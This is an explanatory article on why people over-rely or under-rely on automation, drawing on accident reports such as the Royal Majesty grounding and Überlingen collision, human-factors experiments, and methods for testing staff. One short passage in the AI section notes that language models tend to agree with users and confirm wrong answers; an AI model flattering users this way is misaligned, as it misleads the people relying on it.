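# Over-Reliance and Under-Reliance on Automation: Using Their Causes to Design Training, Procedures and Deployment

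## What are over-reliance and under-reliance, and why study them together?

Automation is any machine or program that carries out part of a task a person would otherwise do, such as holding a ship on course, warning of another aircraft or suggesting a diagnosis. Most automated systems leave a person in charge, who must decide how much to rely on the machine. Over-reliance is following automation, or leaving it unchecked, when doing so gives a worse result than not relying on it. Under-reliance is ignoring automation, or switching it off, when using it would give a better result. Both errors occur in aviation, shipping, process control and medicine, and more recently in work with AI systems.

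The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a well-documented case of over-reliance. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with its autopilot steering by satellite position. Less than an hour later, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position from speed and compass heading that in this case took no account of wind or current. It signalled the change with one second of chirps and a few letters on a small display, and no officer noticed. For the rest of the voyage, some 34 hours, the officers plotted the ship's position from that same receiver while wind and sea pushed the ship westward. The bridge also had a working Loran-C radio-navigation receiver, and regularly comparing the two would have exposed the error. The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be, with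 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) lists the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" first in a probable cause that also covers poor training, design and procedures.

Under-reliance contributed to a collision over southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at the same height at night. A controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later the aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment, known as TCAS, advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out the advisory, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft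 descended. They collided near the town of Überlingen 36 seconds after the first advisory, and all 71 people aboard died. The German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) named the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory and the controller's lateness as immediate causes. It also found the rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had no settled rule for choosing between the two instructions.

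The practical reason for studying the two errors together is that advice based on only one of these accidents would have been bad advice in the other. An organisation that knew only about the first might tell its crews to trust the equipment less, while one that knew only about the second might tell them to trust it more.

### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, which distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use, the neutral term, refers to operators choosing to turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which Parasuraman and Riley said was commonly caused by false alarms.

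Unlike the rest, abuse comes from designers and managers rather than operators. Designers commit it when they automate a function, and managers when they install the automation, without due regard for the effects on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Parasuraman and Riley argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an operator's error may originate in a design or purchasing decision.

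The Royal Majesty fits the description, although the NTSB did not use the word. The cruise line had configured the GPS receiver to fall back on dead reckoning when it lost the satellite signal. The autopilot's manufacturer said that nobody had told it about this during the ship's construction, and the autopilot was not programmed to detect the change. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. Another alarm on the bridge compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, but after the failure both calculations used the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. All this left the officers to monitor a system that almost never required them to intervene.

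Poor design can also push people towards disuse. After a Conrail locomotive passed signals into the path of an Amtrak passenger train in Maryland in January 1987, investigators found tape over a warning whistle in the locomotive's cab. Engineers told reporters that crews sometimes muffled the whistle because it was annoying, according to the Associated Press' *Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says* (1987). The NTSB mainly blamed the engineer's impairment from marijuana for his failure to stop, and listed the muted whistle as a contributing factor.

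Over-reliance leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as when the ship's officers assumed their position was correct because no alarm had sounded. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the automation. For example, a doctor makes an omission error by overlooking a tumour that the software failed to mark, and a commission error by ordering a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it.

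People can make such mistakes through automation bias, a term the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined in 1996 for using the automation's output as a shortcut instead of carefully looking for and weighing other information. For example, the Royal Majesty's second officer told the ship's master that he had seen a buoy when he had not, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that relying on the aid in this way will often be appropriate. It becomes over-reliance when the result is worse than the person would have achieved without the aid.

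Complacency is checking automation less often than a stated standard requires. Older writing treated it as a state of mind, a low level of suspicion, which an investigator can easily read into any accident. Defining it against a standard makes it testable, but the verdict then depends on which standard is used. The Royal Majesty's master required hourly position plots, and his officers made them. Since they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, the plots could not have revealed that the receiver was wrong. The officers met the master's standard but not the NTSB's, which called for deliberate comparison with the Loran-C.

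The goal is appropriate reliance, which means relying on automation when it is the better choice and not otherwise. Researchers define "better" in two ways. Dzindolet and colleagues use the expected result: a rational person relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, judge each case separately, so accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. The two definitions give different results when people cannot tell good advice from bad. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, a person working alone is right 70% of the time, and nothing in any single case indicates which is right. The person's best policy is then to follow the aid every time, but under the case-by-case definition each of the aid's mistakes counts as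 over-reliance. The first definition is more useful for deciding what to tell staff to do, while the second shows how well they tell good advice from bad, which matters when they have some way to check.

### Two operators with the same score

An example shows why an organisation needs to count the two errors separately. Two operators each judge the same 200 yes-or-no cases with an aid that is right in 180 cases and wrong in 20.

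| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 180 cases where the aid is right | 9 (5%) | 17 (9.4%) |
| Errors in the 20 cases where the aid is wrong | 10 (50%) | 2 (10%) |
| Total errors | 19 | 19 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Because there are only two possible answers, an operator who errs when the aid is right has rejected good advice, and one who errs when the aid is wrong has accepted bad advice. A accepts half of the aid's 20 wrong answers. B rejects 18 of them, but also rejects nearly twice as much good advice as A does. A supervisor who sees only their overall accuracy, which is the same, would call them equally good.

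How often each operator agrees with the aid is no better a guide. An operator who could always tell good advice from bad would agree 180 times. A agrees 181 times, which looks almost perfect, and B agrees 165 times. Yet each operator improves on the aid by only one case. The aid alone would have made 20 errors. A overrides it 19 times and is right in 10 of them, which leaves 19 errors. B overrides it 35 times and is right in 18, which also leaves 19 errors.

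Now suppose the organisation warns both operators that the aid makes mistakes and that they should challenge it more. If the warning leads A to catch five more of the aid's errors but also to reject three more pieces of good advice, A's total falls from 19 to 17. B misses only two of the aid's errors. If the warning leads B to catch one of them but also to reject three more pieces of good advice, B's total rises to 21. Even if B caught both, rejecting three more of the 163 pieces of good advice that B now accepts would leave B worse off. A campaign to build confidence in the aid could have the opposite effect, helping B but leading A to accept even more of the aid's mistakes.

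The tie between them also depends on treating all errors as equally serious. If accepting a wrong answer from the aid is ten times as serious as rejecting a right one, A's errors have a weighted total of 109 and B's 37. If rejecting a right answer is ten times as serious, B does worse, with a total of 172 against A's 100.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies test only whether people and AI together do better than people alone, without measuring either kind of error. The table doesn't show whether A would have got those ten cases wrong without any aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only where a person starts with the right answer and gives it up for wrong advice.

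### Both errors with the same machine

Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. In one experiment, the students saw an automated detector's answer before giving their own. They were more likely to make an error when the detector was wrong (a probability of .27) than when it was right (.13), and this difference appeared whether the detector was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

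In other experiments, the students gave their own answer before seeing the detector's. They then chose whether their reward, in cafeteria coupons, would depend on their own answers or the detector's. Of those who had learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own. The same kind of aid was associated with over-reliance in one arrangement and under-reliance in the other. The comparison is loose, because the first figures come from errors on individual slides and the last from a single choice about a reward, and the researchers call the evidence for automation bias indirect. But the results count against the idea that a given machine or group of people has a fixed tendency toward over-reliance or under-reliance.

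In the experiment reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions and could consult two AI systems. On average, they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped by correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had begun with the right answer. But a strong team under-relied on the AI systems, a weak team over-relied on them, and middling teams struck the best balance. A team could also make both errors at once. When one AI system backed a team's wrong answer, under-reliance on correct advice rose to 64.5%, because the team sided with the system that agreed with it.

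### Four decisions

Knowing which error is more common, and where, helps an organisation decide how to train operators, what its policies and procedures should require of them, where to put staff time and money, and whether to deploy the automation at all or change it first. The investigators' recommendations after the Überlingen accident covered all four. *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004), written for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, matches their 19 recommendations to the causes they found. The investigators asked for training that would raise pilots' confidence in collision-avoidance equipment, and for international rules obliging pilots to follow its advisories even against a controller's instructions. They also asked for minimum staffing in the Zurich control centre, where one controller had been working alone while a colleague rested, and for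 changes to the equipment, including a link that would show controllers the advisories pilots receive.

After the Royal Majesty grounding, the NTSB had instead sought to reduce reliance on automation, urging the cruise line to have its officers use more than one source to determine their position. Each set of recommendations addressed the error its investigators had found. Managers also need to know what caused the error, because people can make the same error for different reasons. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) identified three: operators may not recognise that they have a choice between machine and manual work, may misjudge which would do better, or may knowingly pick the worse option. Better information about the machine's record can correct a misjudgement, but it does little for an operator who already knows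 the record and chooses against it.

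## Which causes do the two errors share?

Each of the three causes that Beck and colleagues identified can make a person rely on a machine too much or too little. An airport screener, for example, looks for weapons in X-ray images of luggage and can switch on an automatic detector to help her. The detector does better than she does with some kinds of bag and worse with others.

A baggage screener makes a recognition error if she does not realize that she can choose whether to use the detector. If it is already on when she starts work and nobody has shown her how to search without it, she will use it even for the bags it handles badly. If it is off and she has never heard of it, she will search by eye even when the detector would do better.

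An appraisal error is misjudging whether the person or the automation would do better. If the screener overrates the detector or underrates herself, she will over-rely on it, and the opposite misjudgments will lead her to under-rely on it.

In an intent error, which Beck and colleagues originally called an action error, a person knows which option performs better but chooses the other. The screener might ignore a detector she knows is better than she is because she takes pride in her skill. She might also follow one she knows is worse because it saves effort, or because she expects less blame for a mistake the machine also made.

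Beck and colleagues built their model around the choice between using automation and working by hand. In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, a master's thesis based on a simulated version of the luggage task, Drzakowski (2005) distinguishes this choice from the later decision of how much to monitor the machine once it is running. The three causes also fit this later decision. An operator may not realise she can check the machine, may think checking is unnecessary, or may know she should check but not do it.

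The cause of an error is often hard to infer from the behaviour. In December 1995 an American Airlines crew descending towards Cali, Colombia, typed part of a radio beacon's code into their Boeing 757's flight computer. The computer listed the matching beacons, and the first was at Bogotá, behind the aircraft. The crew selected it, the aircraft began turning towards Bogotá, and shortly afterwards it hit a mountain. Dzindolet and colleagues, who recount the accident, describe the selection as an overlearned behaviour. That suggests a recognition error, since pilots acting from habit may never consider whether to accept the computer's first suggestion. But the crew would have pressed the same keys if they had considered the question and judged the list trustworthy, or if they had known they ought to check but wanted to save time.

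### Reliability and its constancy

Parasuraman and Riley named both the reliability and the consistency of automation as influences on how well people monitor it. People might be expected to check a more reliable machine less, but there is evidence that consistency can matter more than reliability.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main version of the task, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected either 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions throughout, while for others it alternated between those two rates every ten minutes.

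Participants working with constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions that the routine missed, and those working with varying reliability caught 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group over-relied on the routine even when it missed nearly half of all malfunctions, which gave them plenty of reason to watch for themselves. The same researchers later suggested that both groups may have begun with similar trust, and that the fluctuations then made the varying-reliability group more sceptical. They also tried making the signs of a failure more noticeable, but this did not change the result.

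These figures measure how well people caught malfunctions, not how often they checked the gauges. People may have missed malfunctions because they checked less often, which is the obvious explanation, or because they looked at a gauge without taking in what it showed. The experiment is therefore good evidence of over-reliance but only indirect evidence of complacency, which concerns how often people check.

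Findings conflict on whether people rely more on a more reliable system. Dzindolet and colleagues cite two experiments in which people over-relied more on a more reliable system, but in their own soldier-detection work, students did not rely more on a detector that was right 90% of the time than on one that was right 60% of the time. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its staff will adjust their checking to match a machine's record, even after working with the machine for some time.

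### Competing tasks

In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the tracking and fuel tasks, leaving only the monitoring. Participants then caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So the poor detection in the main experiment came from the combination of constant reliability and other work that demanded attention. Tests that give operators a single task can easily fail to reveal this problem.

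Skitka, one of the two psychologists who coined the term automation bias, wrote *Automation*, a report for NASA. It describes an experiment that measured what people lose and gain from an imperfect aid. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as passing a waypoint on a map or a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it was imperfect, but that the gauges and map were always right.

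Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Yet they did better overall because they gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other 12. They averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

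These students were therefore right to use the aid but wrong to leave it unchecked, because a glance at the gauges could have kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. The weight given to each error also matters. If one of the six unannounced events had been an engine fire, the higher overall score would have done little to make up for missing it.

The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it put the figure at about 81% on average, so an inflated opinion of the aid doesn't explain the events they missed. Students who made more errors tended to agree more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the task. This suggests that effort and responsibility are causes, but because students answered the questionnaire at the end of the session, the correlation can't show whether this attitude or the errors came first. It is less clear whether the students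 who thought most highly of the aid made the most errors, because Skitka's text and her table of correlations seem to contradict each other.

Students with and without the aid also rated the task as equally difficult and tracked the target equally well. Competing tasks may change what people give up by checking rather than the total effort, since looking at a gauge means looking away from something else.

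Dzindolet and colleagues argue that other tasks, fatigue and boredom make people more likely to rely on automation, because they increase the effort of doing a job by hand or checking it. The effort of switching between manual and automatic work can lead to either error, because it keeps people in whichever mode they started in. An operator who began with the automation on may leave it on when it is performing badly, while one who began by hand may never turn it on. When a system takes many steps to engage or disengage, its default setting can therefore determine which error is more common.

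### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

To decide whether to use a machine, a person needs to know both how well it works and how well they would do without it. John Lee and Neville Moray studied this comparison in the early 1990s with a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant, in experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days and could operate each of its three subsystems by hand or automatically. One subsystem failed occasionally in either mode. After each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant themselves.

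In Lee and Moray's study, how much people used the automation depended on how they rated its ability relative to their own. People differed strongly, some leaning towards manual control and others towards automation. They rarely changed their minds within a session, even after a failure. This contradicted the theory the study set out to test, which predicted that trust would drop sharply after a failure and then slowly recover. A single visible failure may therefore do little to correct someone who has settled into the wrong choice.

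Whether an operator relies on an aid appropriately depends on her estimates of both its accuracy and her own. Suppose the aid is right in 80% of cases and she is right in 70% when working alone, with nothing to indicate which cases either will get wrong. She should use the aid. If she overrates both by ten percentage points, she compares 90% with 80% and still chooses correctly. If she rates the aid correctly but believes she is right 85% of the time, she under-relies on it. Telling her that the aid is 80% accurate won't help, because she already believes that. She needs to learn her unaided baseline, which is her accuracy on the same task without the aid.

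There are reasons to expect both over-reliance and under-reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues draw on social psychology research showing that people tend to overrate their own performance, which would favour under-reliance. But they also found that people began with high expectations of machines. Before the soldier-detection task, they told students that they would have help from either an automated detector or a previous participant, and that this help would be imperfect. Students expected the detector to make about 14 errors in 200 slides and the person about 46. The students in Skitka's experiment, who had already used their aid, rated it well below its true reliability. The two tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that the same person could overrate a machine on the first day and underrate it a few weeks later.

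Drzakowski's thesis gives only partial support to the idea that people compare their trust in a machine with their confidence in themselves. In her study, 253 students looked for guns and knives in X-ray images and could use an automatic screener. Their trust in the screener, and how much they liked it, affected both their use of it and their monitoring. Their belief in their own ability had no significant effect, either by itself or in combination with trust. The findings may differ because people who run a plant for hours see the results of their own control, while students new to X-ray images have little basis for judging themselves. In either case, it would be a mistake to measure staff's trust in a machine without also measuring their confidence in their own ability.

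### False alarms and misses

An alarm system can fail by sounding when nothing is wrong or by staying silent when something is. Researchers use "compliance" for acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance", in a narrow sense, for taking no action when it is silent. A person can comply too readily while relying too little, or the reverse.

False alarms mainly damage compliance. People who have answered many of them begin to ignore the alarm (the cry-wolf effect) and so miss the occasions when it is right, which is under-reliance. Misses should damage reliance in the narrow sense, since people learn from them that silence does not guarantee safety. But when misses are too rare for people to learn this, people stop checking while the alarm is silent and make an omission error when it does miss an event. An alarm set to catch almost everything can produce both errors in the same operator, who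 ignores its warnings but trusts its silence completely. How often it sounds falsely depends on its threshold and on how common real events are.

Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, cite earlier experiments in which automation prone to false alarms hurt the joint performance of people and machine more than automation prone to misses. Their own experiment followed the two responses over time. Forty-one students each completed 100 ten-second trials in which they tracked a target and decided whether any of four photographs showed a person, who counted as a threat. They could see only one task at a time, and switching took half a second. An aid announced "danger" or "safe". It was right in 70% of its alarms and 84% of its all-clears, but the researchers did not tell the students these rates.

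Between the first 25 trials and the last 25, the share of alarms that students acted on without looking at the photographs rose from 29% to 54%. The share of all-clears they accepted without looking rose from 44% to 65%. Individuals were moving towards fixed habits, rather than all gradually coming to trust the aid. By the end, 20 of the 41 students accepted more than 90% of the all-clears without looking, up from eight at the start. The group split over alarms, with about 15 students acting on more than 90% of them without looking and about as many doing so less than 10% of the time.

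Schuler and Yang class the students at the low end as extreme disusers of the aid. But their measure counts only responses made without looking at the photographs, so this group could include people who looked at them whenever the alarm sounded, which would be a sensible way to use an alarm that is wrong three times in ten. It is also unclear whether the students at the high end were over-relying. The group's detection scores stayed about level across the experiment while its tracking scores rose by more than a quarter, perhaps because students were giving the tracking task more time or had had more practice.

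Whether people can check an alarm also affects how they respond to it. Schuler and Yang describe earlier work in which people who could not check individual alarms were much more likely to follow every alarm or ignore every alarm. When people can't tell a true alarm from a false one, either may be the best policy available. An organisation that sees staff behaving this way should ask whether they had any way to check the alarms before it concludes that they are careless.

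### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

Whether people see the automation's answer before or after giving their own may also influence which error they make. In the soldier-detection experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students who saw the detector's answer first erred more often when it was wrong (.27) than when it was right (.13), although they knew how accurate it was and had unlimited time to decide. Of the students who answered first and then learned that the detector was far better, 81% still preferred to be rewarded for their own answers.

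The evidence is weaker than it looks for the natural interpretation, which is that advice given first replaces a person's own search, while answering first makes the person unwilling to change their answer. The gap between .27 and .13 does not by itself prove over-reliance, because anyone who gives an aid some weight will make more errors when the aid is wrong, even if that weight is exactly right. The students' failure to rely more on the better detectors is a stronger sign of poor judgement.

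The two studies in this comparison also measured reliance differently, one by errors on slides and the other by a single choice about a reward. A student might accept a detector's help on a hard slide and still prefer to be paid for their own work. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would have to change only the order and measure reliance the same way both times.

However, the refusal to switch does not seem to be a fluke of one experiment. Dzindolet and colleagues mention another in which 67% of students ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the aid less than themselves, which seems to be an appraisal error. Others gave moral reasons, saying that they felt obliged to rely on themselves or that it was fairer to be paid for what they had done. About 17% of those paired with a machine gave such a reason,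 as did 44% of those paired with another person's answers. When the aid had done about as well as the students, many said, correctly, that switching would gain them nothing, so their choice was not an error.

### Choosing the worse option knowingly

Moral reasons of this kind point to intent errors, which researchers have studied much less than misjudgements. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) tried to isolate intent errors in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*. They showed participants their own error counts and those of an automated device, so that nobody had to guess which was better. Some participants then chose between relying on their own performance and relying on the device. Others chose between the device and another person, and so had less personal stake in the result.

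Participants who could rely on themselves were more likely to reject the device when it was better, and less likely to accept it when it was worse. The researchers call this a John Henry effect, after the legendary American railway worker who raced a steam drill. Personal investment therefore protects against over-reliance but increases under-reliance. A campaign to give staff more pride in their own judgement could have both effects, even if everyone involved knew the machine's record perfectly.

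High stakes could have a similar effect. Dzindolet and colleagues reason that people work harder when success matters, so they may do tasks themselves that a machine would do better. They mention interviews in which soldiers from the 1991 Gulf War said they had turned off their automated systems. The soldiers may have had good reason to, so this is weak evidence of under-reliance. The researchers are also not entirely consistent, because elsewhere in the report they predict that larger rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in their experiments.

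People may put in less effort when they feel that a machine makes them dispensable. Psychologists call the equivalent behaviour in human groups social loafing. Someone who leaves the checking to a machine for this reason may know that checking would give a better result. Skitka's finding about off-loaded responsibility fits this account, although it does not show that her students knew they were making the worse choice.

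### Advice from AI systems

The factors described so far come mostly from machines that give short verdicts, whereas large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, produce long, fluent text on almost any subject. Many of the factors still apply. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* draws on models in which reliance depends on how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what they expect to gain or lose. These models add the stakes to the comparison between trust and self-confidence. The paper also attributes under-reliance to familiar causes, such as overrating one's own ability or losing trust after seeing a machine make mistakes.

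Competing demands still matter, because people may accept the AI's output without checking it when a task needs more time or attention than they have. Checking an argument several paragraphs long takes far more work than glancing at a gauge, so competing demands could well have a stronger effect with language models than they did in the cockpit simulations.

The main difference is the evidence people use to judge the machine. A confident tone, a tidy structure and citations usually signal expertise in a human writer, but a language model can produce all of them when it is wrong. People may therefore mistake polish for accuracy, an appraisal error that leads to over-reliance. They may also assume that a model skilled at one task is skilled at every task. The finding about constancy may apply too, because a model's accuracy can change greatly from one subject to the next while its tone stays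 the same. Users may then never notice the kind of variation that kept participants alert in the 1993 experiment. This is conjecture, and constancy is not among the main factors the paper lists.

Language models also tend to agree with their users. When an AI confirms a person's wrong answer, the person has less reason to check it and over-relies on the AI. Agreement can also cause under-reliance on a second system, as it did when teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* sided with the AI system that backed their wrong answer. The contrast between strong and weak teams in that experiment fits the older idea that people misjudge their relative ability.

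*Measuring and mitigating overreliance* describes over-reliance as typically unintentional. This may understate how often it is deliberate, because the paper also notes that people rely on AI to save time and reduce their workload. An employee who pastes in an answer she knows she should check first is making an intent error, and she would learn nothing from a warning that the AI makes mistakes.

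### Matching factors to remedies

The table below shows which way each factor usually shifts people's reliance on automation and which type of remedy addresses it. Each type of remedy is chosen to fit the cause, which does not show that a given remedy works in practice.

| Factor | Usual direction of error | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operator does not know there is a choice | Either, depending on the default setting | Training in the available modes; a procedure that makes the choice explicit |
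| Steady reliability alongside other work | Over-reliance, mainly omission errors | Practice with deliberately planted failures; scheduled checks |
| Competing tasks, fatigue or boredom | Over-reliance | More staff time or fewer simultaneous tasks |
| Effort of switching modes | Either, depending on the mode in use | Redesign of controls and defaults |
| Overrating the machine or underrating oneself | Over-reliance | Feedback on the machine's record and the unaided baseline |
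| Underrating the machine or overrating oneself | Under-reliance | The same feedback |
| Frequent false alarms | Under-reliance on alarms | A different alarm threshold; a quick way to check each alarm |
| Very rare misses | Over-reliance on silence | Scheduled checks of the original information |
| Advice before the person's own judgement | Over-reliance, on indirect evidence | A procedure that has people record their own view first |
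| Own judgement before the advice | Under-reliance, on indirect evidence | A procedure for settling disagreements |
| Strong personal investment in unaided work | Under-reliance | Incentives tied to the joint result; firm rules on when to follow the machine |
| Feeling that the machine carries the responsibility | Over-reliance | Clear personal responsibility for checking |
| Fluent, confident AI answers | Over-reliance | Design that shows uncertainty; checks against independent sources |
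| AI that agrees with the user | Over-reliance on that AI; under-reliance on any source that disagrees | Design that reduces agreement for its own sake; asking the AI before stating a view |

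## How can an organisation find where its own operators go wrong?

To choose among these remedies, an organisation has to know which error its own staff make and why. Published experiments can suggest what to look for, but 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, whereas an organisation's staff know the work and have formed habits around their equipment. The organisation will learn more by testing its own staff. It can measure how well they do without the automation, then give them normal cases mixed with planted failures, which are automation errors introduced deliberately and safely. It can then compare their errors when the automation's advice is right and when it is wrong, record what they checked, and ask why they acted as they did.

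Suppose a hospital wants to run such a test on software that marks suspected fractures on X-rays, where a doctor makes the final diagnosis.

### Measuring the unaided baseline

The hospital first needs to know how well its doctors read X-rays without the software, or it may blame the software for fractures they would have missed anyway. It can use archived X-rays for which later scans have shown whether there was a fracture. Half the doctors read the first batch alone and the second batch with the software, and the other half do the reverse. Each X-ray then gets readings with and without the software, and no doctor sees the same X-ray twice.

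Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used an unaided group to check whether people made errors because a fault was hard to diagnose. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system and diagnosed its faults. Forty-two of them had an automated aid, which diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of these students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard and the wrong advice probably accounts for most of the errors.

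An easier method is to ask each doctor for an answer, show the software's, and then ask for a final answer. This shows whether a doctor had the right answer and gave it up. But people who have already given an answer may be less willing to change it, so the test could cause some of the under-reliance it records. If the hospital's doctors normally see the software's marks as soon as they open an X-ray, at least part of the test should also show the marks from the start.

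### Planting failures and scoring the errors

Next, the testers list the ways the software can fail and plant examples of each among the normal cases. They need separate examples because people may handle one kind of failure well and another badly. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that people whose training included missed alarms later made fewer omission errors but no fewer commission errors.

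The table gives invented results for the hospital. The middle column shows how often doctors misread the same X-rays without the software.

| What the software does | Errors without the software | Errors with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Marks a real fracture | 18% | 6% |
| Misses a real fracture | 30% | 50% |
| Leaves healthy bone unmarked | 6% | 3% |
| Marks healthy bone | 10% | 25% |

When the software misses a fracture, doctors miss it too in 50% of readings. These X-rays are hard, and doctors working alone miss the fracture in 30% of readings, so the increase of 20 percentage points is a better measure of over-reliance than the full 50%. The first row shows how much good advice the doctors still reject or overlook.

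The hospital should weight the results by how often the software fails in normal use, rather than simply add up the errors, because a test contains far more failures than normal work does. If the software missed half of the fractures in the test, doctors would miss 28% of fractures with its help and 24% without it, so the software would seem to do harm. If it misses only 5% of fractures in normal use, the same results, weighted to that rate, imply that doctors would miss about 8% with the software and 19% without it.

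A test also needs cases in which the advice is misleading, because an average over typical cases can hide the harm such advice does. Morey and colleagues argued this in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025). They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten past patient cases, with various forms of help from an AI system meant to recognise emergencies. Every form of help improved their assessments when the AI was most accurate and worsened them when it was misleading. A hospital could use the same design to test its own staff, but it could not assume that the study's figures apply to them, because nearly all the participants were students and, with only ten cases, the size of either effect depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose.

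Scoring is harder when the automation writes text, because a draft can be partly right and many answers may be acceptable. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured how closely 47 people's answers to questions about a short story resembled an AI system's suggestions. To estimate how much resemblance to expect anyway, the researchers compared the same AI text with answers by people who had not seen a suggestion. They had checked the suggestions for accuracy and included no misleading ones, so their measure shows how much people adopted, which is not necessarily over-reliance. An organisation could plant a few checkable false statements in AI drafts and count how many remain in the finished documents, as long as it also counts how many correct statements people delete.

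### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

Doctors who accept many wrong answers from software may be following it too often, or on the wrong X-rays. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, devised a way to separate these problems. They define a person's reliance level as the share of cases in which the person ends up choosing the machine's answer, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from it.

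Suppose two doctors, C and D, each initially disagree with the software on 100 X-rays. The software is right about 40 of the 50 sharp images but only 10 of the 50 blurred ones. Each X-ray has two possible answers, so the doctor is right whenever the software is wrong. The best policy is to accept the software's answer on sharp images and keep their own answer on blurred ones, which gives 80 correct answers. Always or never siding with the software gives 50.

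| | Doctor C | Doctor D |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the software on sharp images | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Sides with the software on blurred images | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Reliance level | 50% | 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 25 | 30 |
| Good advice rejected | 25 | 5 |
| Correct answers | 50 | 65 |

(The figures assume that, among images of the same quality, neither doctor can tell when the software is right.)

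Doctor C sides with the software exactly as often as the best policy would, but she pays no attention to image quality. Doctor D does take image quality into account but sides with the software too often. Guo and colleagues express the two problems as shares of the improvement that good choices could bring:

Reliance loss = (R − Rm) / (R − R0)

Discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / (R − R0)

Here B is the person's actual score and R is the best possible score. R0 is the score from always siding with the person or the machine, whichever is better on average. Rm is the best score possible at this person's reliance level. In the example, R is 80 and R0 is 50. Doctor C scored 50 but could have scored 80 at her reliance level, so her reliance loss is zero and her discrimination loss is 100%. Doctor D scored 65, the best score possible at his reliance level, so his reliance loss is 50% and his discrimination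 loss is zero.

The two doctors need different remedies. Doctor C needs to learn when the software fails. Telling her to trust it less would not help, because as long as she ignores image quality, she will get about 50 answers right however often she sides with it. Doctor D already knows when the software fails, and would improve simply by relying on it less.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Participants sided with the AI too often, which the original researchers had suspected was due to the explanations of its answers, but this had little effect on their performance. Most of the loss came from siding with the AI on the wrong questions, which a general warning about over-reliance would not have corrected.

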